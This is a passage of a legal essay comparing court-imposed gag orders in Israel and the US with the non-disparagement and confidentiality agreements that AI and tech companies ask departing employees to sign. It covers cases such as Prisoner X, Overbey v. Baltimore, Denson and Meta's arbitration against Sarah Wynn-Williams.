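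The Supreme Court of Israel's decision 31/24 (2024) shows how demanding that test is. The police suspected several people at a software company of tax offences involving share options, and a magistrate banned publication of all their names. The state wanted the names published and appealed. Two suspects who were senior figures at the company said the publicity would ruin them, because investment was a matter of life or death in high-tech. The Supreme Court refused to hear their further appeal. Financial damage normally accompanies an investigation into financial crime, and the judge saw no reason to treat technology executives differently. He thought investors had a strong interest in knowing about the suspicions.

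The names of two other suspects, a divorced couple, remained secret because a psychiatric report pointed to a real danger to their young daughter. The judge admitted serious doubts about the result, because with the executives' names public, a basic journalistic search would probably lead to the couple. He warned that a gag order can become a "dead letter" in the age of social media, and asked the Knesset to deal with the problem.

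### How the police get a blanket order

A police officer typically asks a magistrates' court for the order while the investigation is under way. The judge hears only the police. Newspapers learn of the order when they receive it and must obey it from then on.

An Israeli gag order can leave news outlets with almost nothing to print. In June 2025 a court in Rishon Lezion banned publication of every detail of an investigation except one approved sentence. Israel National News published that sentence, which said that two Israelis had been arrested on suspicion of security offences under Iranian direction. In another security case, Israel National News reported that a court in Ashkelon had banned publication of all details for 30 days. Police can ask for an extension. Such orders remain routine. Israel National News' *District Court overturns decision to release Samaria security official* (2026)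 reported in October that a court had reversed a decision to release a detained official, whose identifying details were under a gag order.

News organisations can ask the magistrate to lift or narrow the order, then appeal to a district court, and finally ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal again. They pay for this themselves. Landau argues that the cost and delay could discourage them, and that nobody else is there to argue for publication. One challenge, over two Israelis who had disappeared into Gaza, took ten months.

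The most common criticism is that judges approve police requests with little scrutiny. Tali Lieblich, a lawyer who has represented Israeli media in these cases since the 1990s, told Landau that judges sign without serious examination in 99 per cent of cases. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Rachel Dolev, a former chief military censor who defends the use of gag orders, put the approval rate at 100 per cent and said the police and the security service were too quick to ask. Her successor, Sima Vaknin-Gil, agreed that national security requests succeed. None of them had official approval figures, because the courts do not compile any, but similar accounts from two former censors and a media lawyer make the criticism more credible.

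Dolev defends gag orders on practical grounds. She supported one when Hezbollah abducted an Israeli businessman in 2000, because a life was at stake. She also doubts that the press could take part in the first hearing, since the police would have to reveal their evidence to the people they want to keep it from. Lieblich partly agrees, and tells journalists not to bother challenging an order during the first day or two of an investigation. They disagree mainly about what should happen after that. A week's secrecy once seemed short, but Lieblich calls a week "a joke" by the standards of online news, and wants the police to face deadlines of two or three days.

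Short deadlines would also make it harder for the police to use an order to manage their own publicity. Lieblich recalled the investigation into the disappearance of a girl called Rose Pizem, which the whole country knew about. The police refused to lift the gag order, and then a district commander gave a press conference on the case while the order was still in force. The Jerusalem Post's *One gag order reform vote passes, ‘revolutionary’ bill fails* reports that the Knesset voted down a bill to make orders shorter, narrower and easier to challenge.

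Secrecy can also hurt the people an investigation is meant to help. In 2026 Israel's Supreme Court temporarily barred publication of the name of a man whom the singer Shay-Li Atari accuses of raping her in 2011. The Jerusalem Post reports that the judge saw a very strong public interest in naming him, but first wanted to examine a claim that publicity could drive him to suicide. Atari replied that without his name, other women he may have harmed cannot tell that they are talking about the same man. Witnesses to a dangerous product can face the same problem, because each may think theirs is the only case.

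### Military censorship is a separate system

Israel also has a military censor, and foreign reports often confuse its decisions with gag orders. Before publication, journalists must submit articles on security matters to the censor, which may cut or block them. Index on Censorship reports that in 2023 the censor blocked 613 articles and cut parts of 2,703. In 2024 it blocked 1,635 and cut parts of 6,265, according to Portside's *Breaking New Records, Israel Sees Unprecedented Spike in Media Censorship* (2025).

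The censor reviews one article at a time, whereas a gag order bans a subject for everyone. The Supreme Court also allows the censor to block a story only if it is nearly certain to damage state security. That is hard to show for anything the foreign press has already published, so from the late 1990s security agencies increasingly went to the courts. In 1999 the attorney general decided that the censor could no longer approve information that a court had banned, as The Jerusalem Post's *Background* explains. Vaknin-Gil thought this was a mistake, because a censor can release details as they stop being sensitive, while a gag order stays as it is until somebody goes back to court.

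Nobody knows how many gag orders Israel's courts issue. According to +972 Magazine, no state body monitors them. When Landau used the freedom of information law to ask, the courts counted 186 requests for gag orders in 2011 and 231 in 2015, but could not say how many were granted. A court spokesperson once explained that some orders are themselves secret and so cannot be entered into the system.

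Landau's best-known finding, that orders roughly tripled in 15 years, seems to rest on the number of orders that reached Haaretz's news desk, about 70 in 2000 and 200 in 2015. That count drops to about 30 in 2012 and jumps to 235 the next year, and Landau doubts the figures for 2011 and 2012. Changes in the newspaper's record-keeping could explain much of the rise. The courts' own figures show an increase of about a quarter in four years, and no newer official count appears to be public. Vaknin-Gil says national security orders fell during her time as censor, to between 10 and 20 a year, which would mean that most orders come from ordinary criminal cases.

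### Orders that nobody could mention

Kamm's documents suggested that the Israeli army had approved killing wanted men in the West Bank when it could probably have arrested them. She was put under house arrest in December 2009, and a court order barred the press from reporting the case or the order itself. When foreign outlets broke the story, the newspaper Yediot Ahronoth printed a translation of an American article with the forbidden sentences blacked out. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) pressed the attorney general to act, and the court partly lifted the order on 8 April 2010 (ACRI, 2010).

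By then Israel was holding another secret prisoner, who became known as Prisoner X. In February 2010 the security service had arrested Ben Zygier, an Australian who had moved to Israel and reportedly worked for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. According to the European Journalism Observatory, the gag order forbade anyone to mention that it existed. OpenAI's exit agreement contained a similar term.

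Zygier hanged himself in his cell in December 2010. +972 Magazine's *Archaic gag order lifted* recounts that an Israeli news site published details of the suicide and quickly had to remove them. Journalists who knew something of the case tried and failed to get the order lifted. One of them recalled in Al-Monitor (2013) that the judge would not even let him reprint foreign news items about a mysterious prisoner, and that he had to leave the episode out of a book.

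The secret held until 12 February 2013, when the Australian broadcaster ABC named Zygier. The prime minister's office summoned Israeli editors to an urgent meeting and asked them not to publish. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Prisoner X' case strains Israelis' longtime acceptance of censorship* describes how Israelis were already sharing the foreign reports on social networks by then. Reuters got round the restrictions by filing its story from London, according to the New Statesman (2013). Haaretz had to take down its own version, so it reported instead that the prime minister's office had asked editors to suppress an embarrassing story.

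The order stayed in force for another 24 hours. Vaknin-Gil told Landau that officials had known the broadcast was coming and wanted to cancel the order, but that the paperwork took a day. The attorney general considered a criminal investigation of Haaretz but decided against it, warning that he might investigate the paper in future.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended the secrecy by saying that Israel protects defendants' rights as well as any other country but faces greater threats. That may justify hiding what an intelligence officer did, at least for a time, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that the state was holding a man in isolation and that he had died there. Dan Yakir, a lawyer at the civil rights association, told WFAE (2013) that he had heard about the prisoner two years earlier and had raised the man's isolation with the attorney general. The gag order prevented him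 from telling the public.

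## How a contract differs from a court order

Contracts and court orders differ in most of the ways that matter to someone with something to report. A court order can bind people who never agreed to it. A judge barred Dan Yakir and every newspaper in Israel from speaking about Prisoner X, although Yakir had never promised to keep quiet. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, could say what she liked about the company's judgement until she signed its exit papers, which bound only her.

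| | Contract with an AI company | Court order in New Zealand or Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company writes the terms; the employee accepts or refuses | A judge, usually because a defendant or the police asked |
| Justification | The company needs none | A harm that the law recognises, such as extreme hardship or damage to an investigation |
| Who can object | Only the person asked to sign | News organisations can, though in Israel usually only once the order exists |
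| Duration | Often for life | Usually until a hearing, a trial or a set date; some New Zealand orders are permanent |
| Exceptions | Any in the contract, plus disclosures that the law protects | Any that the judge or the statute allows |
| Secrecy about the silence itself | OpenAI required it until 2024 | Unusual, but some Israeli orders forbade any mention of themselves |
| Whom it binds | The people who signed | Everyone in the country |
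| Penalty | Damages, or the loss of severance pay or equity | Prosecution; in New Zealand, up to six months in prison |
| Review | Only if the two sides end up in a dispute, often before a private arbitrator | Appeal to a higher court |

A judge is supposed to weigh the public interest before ordering someone to stay silent, although some judges do so carelessly. Nobody is required to do this when a company's lawyer adds a non-disparagement clause to an exit agreement.

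Nobody is likely to consider it later, either, because a judge has no reason to read a clause that the employee obeys. *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025) points out that courts typically see an NDA only when one side alleges a breach and is willing to argue about it in public. Those disputes are probably a poor guide to how people normally use the agreements.

### Is a clause a "private gag order"?

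Critics often describe these contracts in the language of court orders. For example, the city of Baltimore obtained a promise of silence from a woman who accused its police of beating her. When a court refused to enforce that promise, the editor of a local news site welcomed the defeat of "these 'gag orders'" in a statement that the ACLU of Maryland published.

The phrase suits OpenAI's old terms quite well, because they were as secret as the court order about Ben Zygier. They also deterred people at least as strongly as the criminal law might. Leo Molloy's fine for naming Grace Millane's killer was small compared with the equity Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose just for declining to promise silence.

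A court imposes a gag order without seeking anyone's agreement or paying for it, whereas Anthropic sought departing employees' agreement to its severance terms and paid them for it. A former employee who breaks such a contract by calling a chief executive reckless may face a ruinous claim for damages but won't go to prison for it, because breaking a contract is not in itself a crime.

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, so a reporter who receives a confidential test result from a former employee has broken no promise. The company might still sue the reporter for helping the employee break one. Fenster (2025) concludes in *Breach Agents* that such a claim should fail in most cases, partly because that kind of lawsuit has limits and partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. He finds the question harder when the reporter acted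 wrongfully or the information is purely private. By contrast, an Israeli newspaper under a court's blanket gag order would break the law by printing the same story.

A contract can still deter people who never signed it. In 1995 the American broadcaster CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, because its lawyers feared it could be liable for inducing him to breach a confidentiality agreement.

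### Why an American judge could seldom order the same silence

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it is published. The leading case concerned the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, which in the 1920s mixed antisemitic abuse with accusations that the city's police were colluding with gangsters. A judge shut it down under a Minnesota law that allowed courts to close a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance.

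The US Supreme Court overturned that ban in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, by five votes to four. Under the Minnesota law, a publisher could stay in business only by satisfying a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them for good reasons. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He thought officials who were falsely accused should sue for libel afterwards. He allowed a few exceptions, such as the sailing dates of wartime troop ships, obscenity and incitement to violence. The decision did not depend on whether the newspaper's accusations were true.

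*Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) concerned a gag order that was modest by Israeli standards. In October 1975, police arrested Erwin Simants for the murder of six members of a family in Sutherland, a Nebraska town of about 850 people. A judge worried that news coverage would make it impossible to find an impartial jury, so he barred the press from reporting five subjects, including a confession that prosecutors had already presented in open court. He also barred it from reporting the exact nature of the order. The restrictions ended about ten weeks later, when the court had chosen a jury.

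All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted against the order. Chief Justice Warren Burger examined how heavy the coverage was likely to be, whether something milder could protect the trial, and whether a ban would work. He accepted that the coverage would be intense, but found that the judge could only speculate about its effect on jurors. Nobody had shown that other measures, such as limiting what lawyers, police and witnesses could say, would fail. Burger also doubted that a local court could control distant news organisations, or that keeping the story out of the newspapers would stop rumours in such a small town. New Zealand had the same trouble controlling distant news organisations when British newspapers named Millane's killer.

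Burger said that the threat of a later penalty "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it. He did not rule out all prior restraints, but three of his colleagues would have ruled out using them to protect a trial, and a fourth doubted that any could be justified.

Judges have occasionally tried to restrain the press since then. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Blocking media gags* describes one who restrained coverage of the Quattrone trial and refused to lift the order when news organisations objected. A federal appeals court overruled him in 2005.

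An American judge would therefore almost certainly refuse an AI company's request to permanently bar the press from criticising its safety record. The company might have a better chance if a newspaper were about to print working instructions for a nerve agent, because the danger would be direct and severe. But that argument wouldn't easily apply to a report that the company's model had failed a safety test.

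### Why a contract escapes most of that scrutiny

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies like OpenAI. But when a company sues over a broken promise, it asks a court, which is part of the government, to make the speaker pay. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Company* (1991), where newspapers had broken a promise to a source.

During Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, a Republican called Dan Cohen gave reporters court records about a rival candidate for lieutenant governor, including her past conviction for stealing $6 worth of sewing materials. The reporters promised not to name him. Their editors decided his role was part of the story, so two newspapers named him, and his employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $700,000. An appeal court cut that to $200,000, and Minnesota's highest court took away the rest because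 it thought penalising the newspapers would violate the First Amendment.

The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It accepted that a court exercises government power when it enforces a promise. But Minnesota's rule about promises applied to everybody, not just the press. When they made the promise, the newspapers themselves, not the state, chose which words would be penalised, so the majority called the restriction "self-imposed". It sent the case back to Minnesota to decide whether Cohen should get his money.

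A company can use the same reasoning against a former employee who becomes a source. It can argue that she chose the restriction and that the court is only applying ordinary contract law, so the company does not have to meet anything like the test in the Nebraska case when it asks for damages.

The decision may not cover every non-disparagement clause. Cohen sued over the loss of his job and some of his earning power, not damage to his reputation, so the majority found that he was not trying to avoid the strict rules for libel. A company that sued a former researcher for harming its reputation with a true statement would come much closer to trying to avoid those rules. Her lawyer could reasonably argue that *Cohen* doesn't apply, though the company would reply that she had imposed the restriction on herself.

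When a company asks a court to order someone to obey a non-disparagement clause, the constitutional argument may not decide the case. Wessel (2018) considers the basic constitutional questions relatively settled. The outcome depends mostly on whether the speaker gave up her free speech rights and whether enforcement would violate public policy.

### When the government buys the silence

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. After serving in Vietnam, he left the agency in 1976 and published a book about its activities there without showing it to anyone at the CIA. For the purposes of the lawsuit that followed, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

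In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six justices of the US Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp. They ordered him to hand over his profits from the book, for which he had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued, and left in place an order to submit future manuscripts for review. The majority dealt with his free speech argument in a footnote. It noted that he had signed voluntarily, had confirmed the promise when he left, and had held a position of trust with frequent access to secrets. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources were breaking off contact because they feared exposure. The majority also thought that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on Snepp without any agreement, so it did not base the decision on his consent alone.

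Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected that Snepp had not revealed any of the secrets the agreement existed to protect. If Snepp had submitted the book, the CIA would have had to clear it unchanged. Stevens considered the requirement a form of prior restraint on a citizen's right to criticise his government, and thought a writer who knows an official will read the manuscript is bound to hold back.

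Ashley Overbey agreed to limit what she said publicly as part of a settlement with the city of Baltimore. She had called the police to report a burglary and, by her account, officers beat her, tasered her and arrested her in her own home. She sued, and during the two years or so that the case took, she and her children became homeless. She then settled for $63,000. The agreement allowed her to say publicly only that a satisfactory settlement had occurred, and the city could take back half the money if she said more. It did not restrict the city, whose chief lawyer described her as "hostile" while the payment was awaiting approval.

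Overbey replied to commenters on a newspaper's website who suggested that she had provoked the police to get a payout. The city then withheld $31,500. After her lawyer's fee, she was left with about $11,000.

In *Overbey v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2019), two of the three judges on a panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the city could not enforce the clause in Overbey's settlement. They treated the clause as a waiver of her free speech rights, which is binding only if she made it knowingly and voluntarily and if harm to public policy does not outweigh the interest in enforcing it. Overbey said she had not understood how far the clause went, but the judges did not need to decide that because they found the public's interest in open debate about the police stronger than any interest the city put forward. They considered the city's wish to avoid bad publicity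 no reason to silence a critic. The city also argued that Overbey shouldn't be paid for a silence she hadn't kept, and the judges replied that this made half the settlement hard to distinguish from hush money.

In a footnote, the Fourth Circuit explained why Snepp's case was different. The CIA had given Snepp access to confidential information in return for a promise, whereas Overbey knew what had happened in her own house. The CIA's agreement also left room for criticism, at least in principle, because Snepp could publish whatever survived the agency's review and could challenge its cuts in court. Baltimore's clause had no such procedure, and it covered Overbey's opinions and facts already in public court files. The distinction is less clear than the footnote suggests, because Snepp forfeited his earnings even though the government did not claim his book contained secrets. But it roughly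 matches the difference between a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause.

A former AI researcher can't simply rely on Overbey's victory, because Baltimore was a government paying one of its critics to stay silent. The Fourth Circuit called enforcing an agreement between two private parties "fundamentally different". The researcher would have to argue from the public policy rules of ordinary contract law, which also let judges weigh the harm that enforcement would do.

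Some legal scholars want judges to use those rules much more boldly. Hoffman and Lampmann argue in *Hushing Contracts* (2019) that courts should generally refuse to enforce hush agreements, especially those drawn up by organisations, because they harm people outside the deal. Gordon wants state courts to recognise a public policy of free expression strong enough to void some NDAs. If judges adopted either proposal, a promise not to criticise a company's published safety policy would be an obvious candidate for being struck down. A promise to protect model weights would be much more likely to survive, since Garfield (1998) sees powerful arguments for enforcing agreements that protect trade secrets.

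### Who consented?

Judge Quattlebaum, who dissented in Overbey's case, gave the best argument for enforcing an agreement to stay silent. Overbey had a lawyer, she accepted money, and the agreement spelled out what she would lose by speaking. She had also always been free to say nothing about her arrest. If she had stayed silent without being paid, the public would have learned just as little, and nobody would have accused her of wronging it. Quattlebaum could not see how she harmed the public's rights by agreeing in writing to do something she was already entitled to do. This argument cannot justify a gag order, because a gag order silences people who never agreed to stay silent.

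Ferzan (2024), in *NDAs*, raises the related difficulty that banning such agreements because they harm third parties may presuppose that the signer has a duty to rescue those people. That is a lot to ask of someone like Overbey, who had been badly hurt and needed the money. It is less strange to ask it of a researcher who helped build a dangerous model, but many people would still hesitate to say that she must give up her savings to warn strangers.

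The usual reply is that the public loses the information without having agreed to. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Cohen*, objected to treating free speech as a right that belongs to the speaker alone, because much of its value lies in helping citizens govern themselves. American law partly recognises the public's interest, since the First Amendment also protects a right to receive information (Jones and Hamrick 2019). The *Baltimore Brew*, a news site, joined Overbey's lawsuit on that basis because people who had settled with the city were refusing its interviews. The city argued that these people weren't willing speakers because they had agreed not to talk. The Fourth Circuit let the *Brew*'s claim proceed, reasoning that a person who would talk if the agreement allowed it can count as willing.

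That answer also exposes a weakness in Quattlebaum's argument, because a person who keeps quiet by choice can change her mind. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company in May with mild doubts, and in November the company releases a model that she thinks is dangerous. She can criticise the release the same afternoon if she signed nothing, but if she signed a lifelong non-disparagement clause, she has to decide whether a warning is worth risking her savings, and the public may never hear it. Refusing to enforce her promise wouldn't oblige her to speak, so the case for refusing doesn't depend on her having a duty to rescue anyone. Companies would pay her less for a silence they couldn't enforce, but the public has a strong claim to hear the warning, and that counts against her loss.

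A contract can be fairer to the speaker than a court order because she consents to it, provided she had a real choice. OpenAI's departing staff had much less choice than Overbey, who had a lawyer. Even an employee who signs freely can't consent on behalf of people who might need her warning. A judge deciding whether to issue a suppression order is at least supposed to consider those people.

Hrdy and Seaman (2024) propose that courts treat confidentiality agreements as unenforceable by default where they go beyond trade secrets, unless the employer proves that the terms are reasonably related to protecting legitimately secret information. This would bring some of the discipline of court orders to employment contracts. An AI company could probably meet that test for an unpublished training method, but would have more trouble justifying a clause covering everything an employee learned at work.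 The proposal doesn't directly address a bare promise not to criticise.

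## How companies enforce the clauses, and why unenforced clauses still deter

When a company thinks a former employee has broken a clause, its lawyers usually start by sending her a letter. They tell her what she signed, list what she said and demand that she stop. The company doesn't have to prove anything to send the letter, and a lawyer can write it in a few hours. She has to pay a lawyer of her own to find out whether the threat is serious. If she takes her article down, the dispute ends.

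Companies can also send legal letters to people who never signed an agreement with them. In March 2025 the publisher Macmillan announced *Careless People*, a memoir by the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams. According to Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) in her later lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, Meta's lawyers wrote to Macmillan the day after the announcement. They suggested that the book might contain false statements about Meta and its executives, and did not mention any contract with her. Macmillan published the book anyway. A small AI safety group with no legal budget might have been more cautious about publishing a former employee's account.

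### Beyond the letter

If the company still holds money or equity that a former employee has earned, it can refuse to hand it over. The former employee, rather than the company, then has to sue, pay a lawyer and prove her case. The city of Baltimore did this to Ashley Overbey when it kept half her settlement, and OpenAI's old exit papers would have allowed the company to do it with vested equity. Severance gives the company less leverage once paid, because the company has to go to court or arbitration to recover it.

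To win damages, a company normally has to prove that a valid agreement existed, that the speaker broke it, and that the breach caused a loss of a specific amount. The loss is often the hardest to prove. Suppose a former researcher writes that a company's safety testing is careless, and a large customer leaves a month later. The customer may have left because of the article, the price or a rival's better model. OpenAI's old agreement made the speaker liable for "all damages", but OpenAI would still have had to prove what they were.

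Some agreements fix a sum for each breach in advance, known as liquidated damages, so that the company can claim a large amount without proving how much the breach harmed it. Courts generally enforce such a term if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely harm, and refuse if it was really a punishment. In California, where most of the large AI companies are based, the person challenging the sum usually has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

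In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. A former employee can therefore defeat the company's claim and still lose a large part of her savings. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs. In London, that rule helps a former Google DeepMind researcher who has a strong defence, but if she loses, she may have to pay Google's lawyers as well as her own.

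Damages come after the criticism is public. A company that wants to prevent the criticism, or stop the speaker from repeating it, asks for an injunction, a court order to do or not do something. To get a temporary one from an American court, the company generally has to show that it will probably win the case and that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Anyone who defies an injunction can be fined or even jailed for contempt. But the speaker can object that an injunction against criticism is a prior restraint, which American judges strongly dislike.

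A company can also bring the same claims in private arbitration. The arbitrator can award damages and can often order someone to stop speaking. In employment cases the employer often pays most of the arbitrator's fees, particularly where it imposed the arbitration clause, but each side pays its own lawyers unless the agreement or the law shifts that cost. An arbitrator can't jail someone who ignores an award, so the company has to ask a court to enforce it. The court won't normally retry the case, and under the Federal Arbitration Act it can cancel an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding his powers.

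### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta used nearly all of these tools against Wynn-Williams. It fired her as director of global public policy in August 2017, and two weeks later she signed a severance agreement in which she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or its management to anyone. The agreement allowed good-faith opinions in her later work, but only if they were "not disparaging". It also sent disputes to arbitration. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that, according to Meta, she accepted a payout of $780,000.

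By her account, she had no real choice but to sign, because the dismissal had cost her unvested shares that would now be worth about $8 million, she was recovering from a life-threatening childbirth, and she needed the health insurance that came with the agreement. She also says Meta required her to sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' hotels and travel, and then never paid most of it. If an arbitrator or a court accepts this last claim, the ruling could free her from the agreement, because a serious breach by one side can release the other.

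On 7 March 2025, four days before the book came out, Meta began an arbitration and asked for an emergency order to stop publication. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March. Wynn-Williams was absent because, she says, Meta had sent the notice to an old email address that it knew she didn't use. Gowen ruled the next day. He found that Meta had established "a likelihood of success on the merits" (TheWrap, *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*) and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order (Insurance Journal, 2025).

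Meta has since overstated this ruling. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. Gowen had ruled only that Meta would probably be able to show this at a full hearing.

Gowen refused to stop the book itself, because he had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that Macmillan stood by the memoir, which became a number one bestseller. But Gowen's order barred the author from promoting the book or criticising Meta. She also had to stop distributing the book or repeating her earlier criticisms, so far as she had control, and retract those criticisms where she could. The order exempted only statements that two sections of the severance agreement allowed.

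Meta's ban on criticism applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". Meta calls her book "riddled with false claims", but by her account it has never sued her for defamation, where she could have defended herself by proving that what she wrote was true. Arbitration over the contract lets Meta try to silence her without arguing over whether the book is true. An AI company could do the same to a former researcher who said it had ignored a dangerous test result, and the public might never find out whether it had.

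### What counts as promoting a book

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order within a week, and he refused on 31 March. By then she had had a chance to make her case, but to the same arbitrator who had already ruled against her. According to her complaint, he also suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators in the United States or Europe, because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public.

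She testified to a US Senate subcommittee nine days later anyway. Meta declined to comment on whether it would seek penalties over the testimony. The penalty requests she describes concern festivals and talks, so formal testimony seems to have been safer for her than an ordinary conversation with a legislator's staff would have been. Legislators writing AI laws rely heavily on such conversations to learn what to ask in a formal hearing. She has turned down invitations from the British and European parliaments. Her British publisher, Pan Macmillan, says in its statement *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* that the order barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament.

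In the arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus other damages and the book earnings it attributes to the breaches. Wynn-Williams says she has declined hundreds of invitations to speak about the book. If she had accepted 200 of them and the arbitrator had treated each talk as a separate breach, the fixed sums alone would have come to $10 million.

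In March 2026 Meta asked for further penalties, this time accusing her of breaking the emergency order. It wanted $1,500 for each violation, its legal fees and her income from speaking events in Britain. She had spoken there about subjects such as AI and digital warfare and, by her account, had never mentioned Meta or the book. Meta objected that other people at the events had mentioned the book or held up a copy. One of its lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs.

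In April, the arbitrator who had taken over the case told her that she would probably violate the order if she appeared anywhere she knew, or should have known, her presence was likely to encourage sales of the book. Her lawyers asked exactly which appearances would violate it, and he declined to say. On 31 May, she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for more penalties over that appearance too, arguing that the other panellists were critics of the company and that her silence had drawn attention to the book.

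Meta is probably right that Wynn-Williams's silence helps sell her book. Maitlis (2026) reports in *Emily Maitlis's diary* that more than 13 million people have watched a video in which the podcast's presenters had to send Wynn-Williams out of the studio before they could discuss her work. But if even silence can count as promotion, she has no safe way to appear in public. On her lawyers' worst-case reading of the order, she can't be near her own book in an airport shop. Maitlis goes too far in stating this as fact, since no arbitrator is reported to have adopted that reading, but Wynn-Williams still has to decide whether to risk being the test case.

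### The position in December 2026

On 25 June 2026, Wynn-Williams sued in a federal court in California, asking it to cancel the emergency order and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. She argues that she signed under duress, that the clause violates public policy, and that an arbitrator can't impose a prior restraint that no court could lawfully order. According to Law360's summary, Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money.

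She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court despite an arbitration clause, since the book accuses her former boss of harassing her. This argument would not help someone whose complaint was about an AI model's safety. The exception can also be narrow. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) reports that a judge in New York sent another former Meta employee's retaliation claims to arbitration because her lawsuit did not adequately allege sexual harassment.

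The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026. Neither a result from that hearing nor a ruling from the California court on the emergency order appears to be public. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* described the order as still restricting her on 2 December. She had given the annual Orwell Lecture in London the week before, and had to avoid discussing her own case directly.

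Soon after the book came out, legal experts told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that federal and California labour laws protected both the book and its author. They may be right, but a person with the better legal argument can still be kept silent until somebody rules on it. Gowen's order was meant to be temporary, and it has now lasted about 20 months.

### Why a judge struck down the Trump campaign's clauses

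Jessica Denson's case is an encouraging precedent for people who have signed broad clauses, though her victory was slow. She worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and signed an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. After she sued the campaign over alleged discrimination and harassment, it took her to arbitration and demanded $1.5 million. The arbitrator ordered her to pay about $50,000 towards the campaign's legal costs, but a New York appeals court threw out that award in 2020.

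In March 2021 Paul Gardephe, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President* that the campaign's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were both unenforceable against Denson. The confidentiality clause covered anything Trump insisted should remain private. He could decide this after a former employee had spoken, so she couldn't know in advance what was covered. The non-disparagement clause protected Trump, his relatives and hundreds of companies, most of which had nothing to do with Denson's job. Neither clause had an end date.

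New York courts enforce restrictions on former employees only if the restrictions go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require and don't unduly burden the employee or harm the public. Gardephe thought these clauses failed that test and were too vague to form a definite agreement. He also concluded from the campaign's earlier cases that it had used the clauses to suppress speech it disliked rather than in good faith to protect legitimate interests.

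Parts of this reasoning would help a former AI researcher, because OpenAI's old clause also lasted for life and "disparaging" is vague when applied to an argument about whether a safety policy is adequate. But the AI companies' clauses, as far as they are known, mainly protect one company and its people, so a judge might find them much easier to interpret than a promise covering hundreds of businesses. Gardephe was also a trial judge applying New York law, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow him.

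Whether a judge or an arbitrator hears these disputes may matter as much as the wording of the clauses. Judge Gardephe explained his reasons in a public ruling that anyone with a similar contract can read. But the ruling came more than three years after the campaign demanded $1.5 million from Denson, and it freed only her. The campaign agreed to release its other 2016 staff in a settlement two years later.

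### The cost of a small risk

A former employee deciding whether to publish has to consider how likely the company is to enforce the clause, how likely she is to lose, and how much the dispute would cost. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested equity, which her agreement allows the company to cancel if she criticises it. Her lawyer estimates a 30 per cent chance that the company will act on a critical article, and a 90 per cent chance that she would win if it did. She therefore has a 3 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.1) of losing the equity, which is an expected loss of $60,000. If a defence would cost her $150,000 that she couldn't recover, the 30 per cent chance of needing one adds $45,000, bringing the total expected loss to $105,000.

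So publishing costs her $105,000 on average, even if her defence works nine times out of ten. She probably earns little or nothing from the article, which mostly benefits other people. Even with a perfect defence, she would still face the $45,000.

The average understates the risk for most families, because losing nearly everything is much worse than losing a small amount many times over. Economists often account for this by assuming that people care about proportional changes in their wealth. On that assumption, and ignoring legal fees, a 3 per cent chance of falling from $2.35 million to $350,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about $130,000, more than twice the expected loss of $60,000.

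She also has to guess the percentages, because arbitrations are mostly private and she can't look up how often companies act or how often people like her win. If fear leads her to put the company's chance of acting at 50 per cent and her chance of losing at 20 per cent, the expected loss of equity rises to $200,000.

By pursuing one person, a company can lead hundreds of others to raise their estimates of the risk. Wynn-Williams alleges that Meta wanted to frighten others, which is hard to prove, but Meta did publish the emergency order on its own website. Enforcement can also publicise the criticism. Suing a safety researcher would draw attention to her warning, and Meta's attempt to stop *Careless People* surely helped to publicise the book. That should make AI companies reluctant to enforce their clauses, but it is little comfort to someone who could lose most of her family's savings if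 a company did so anyway.

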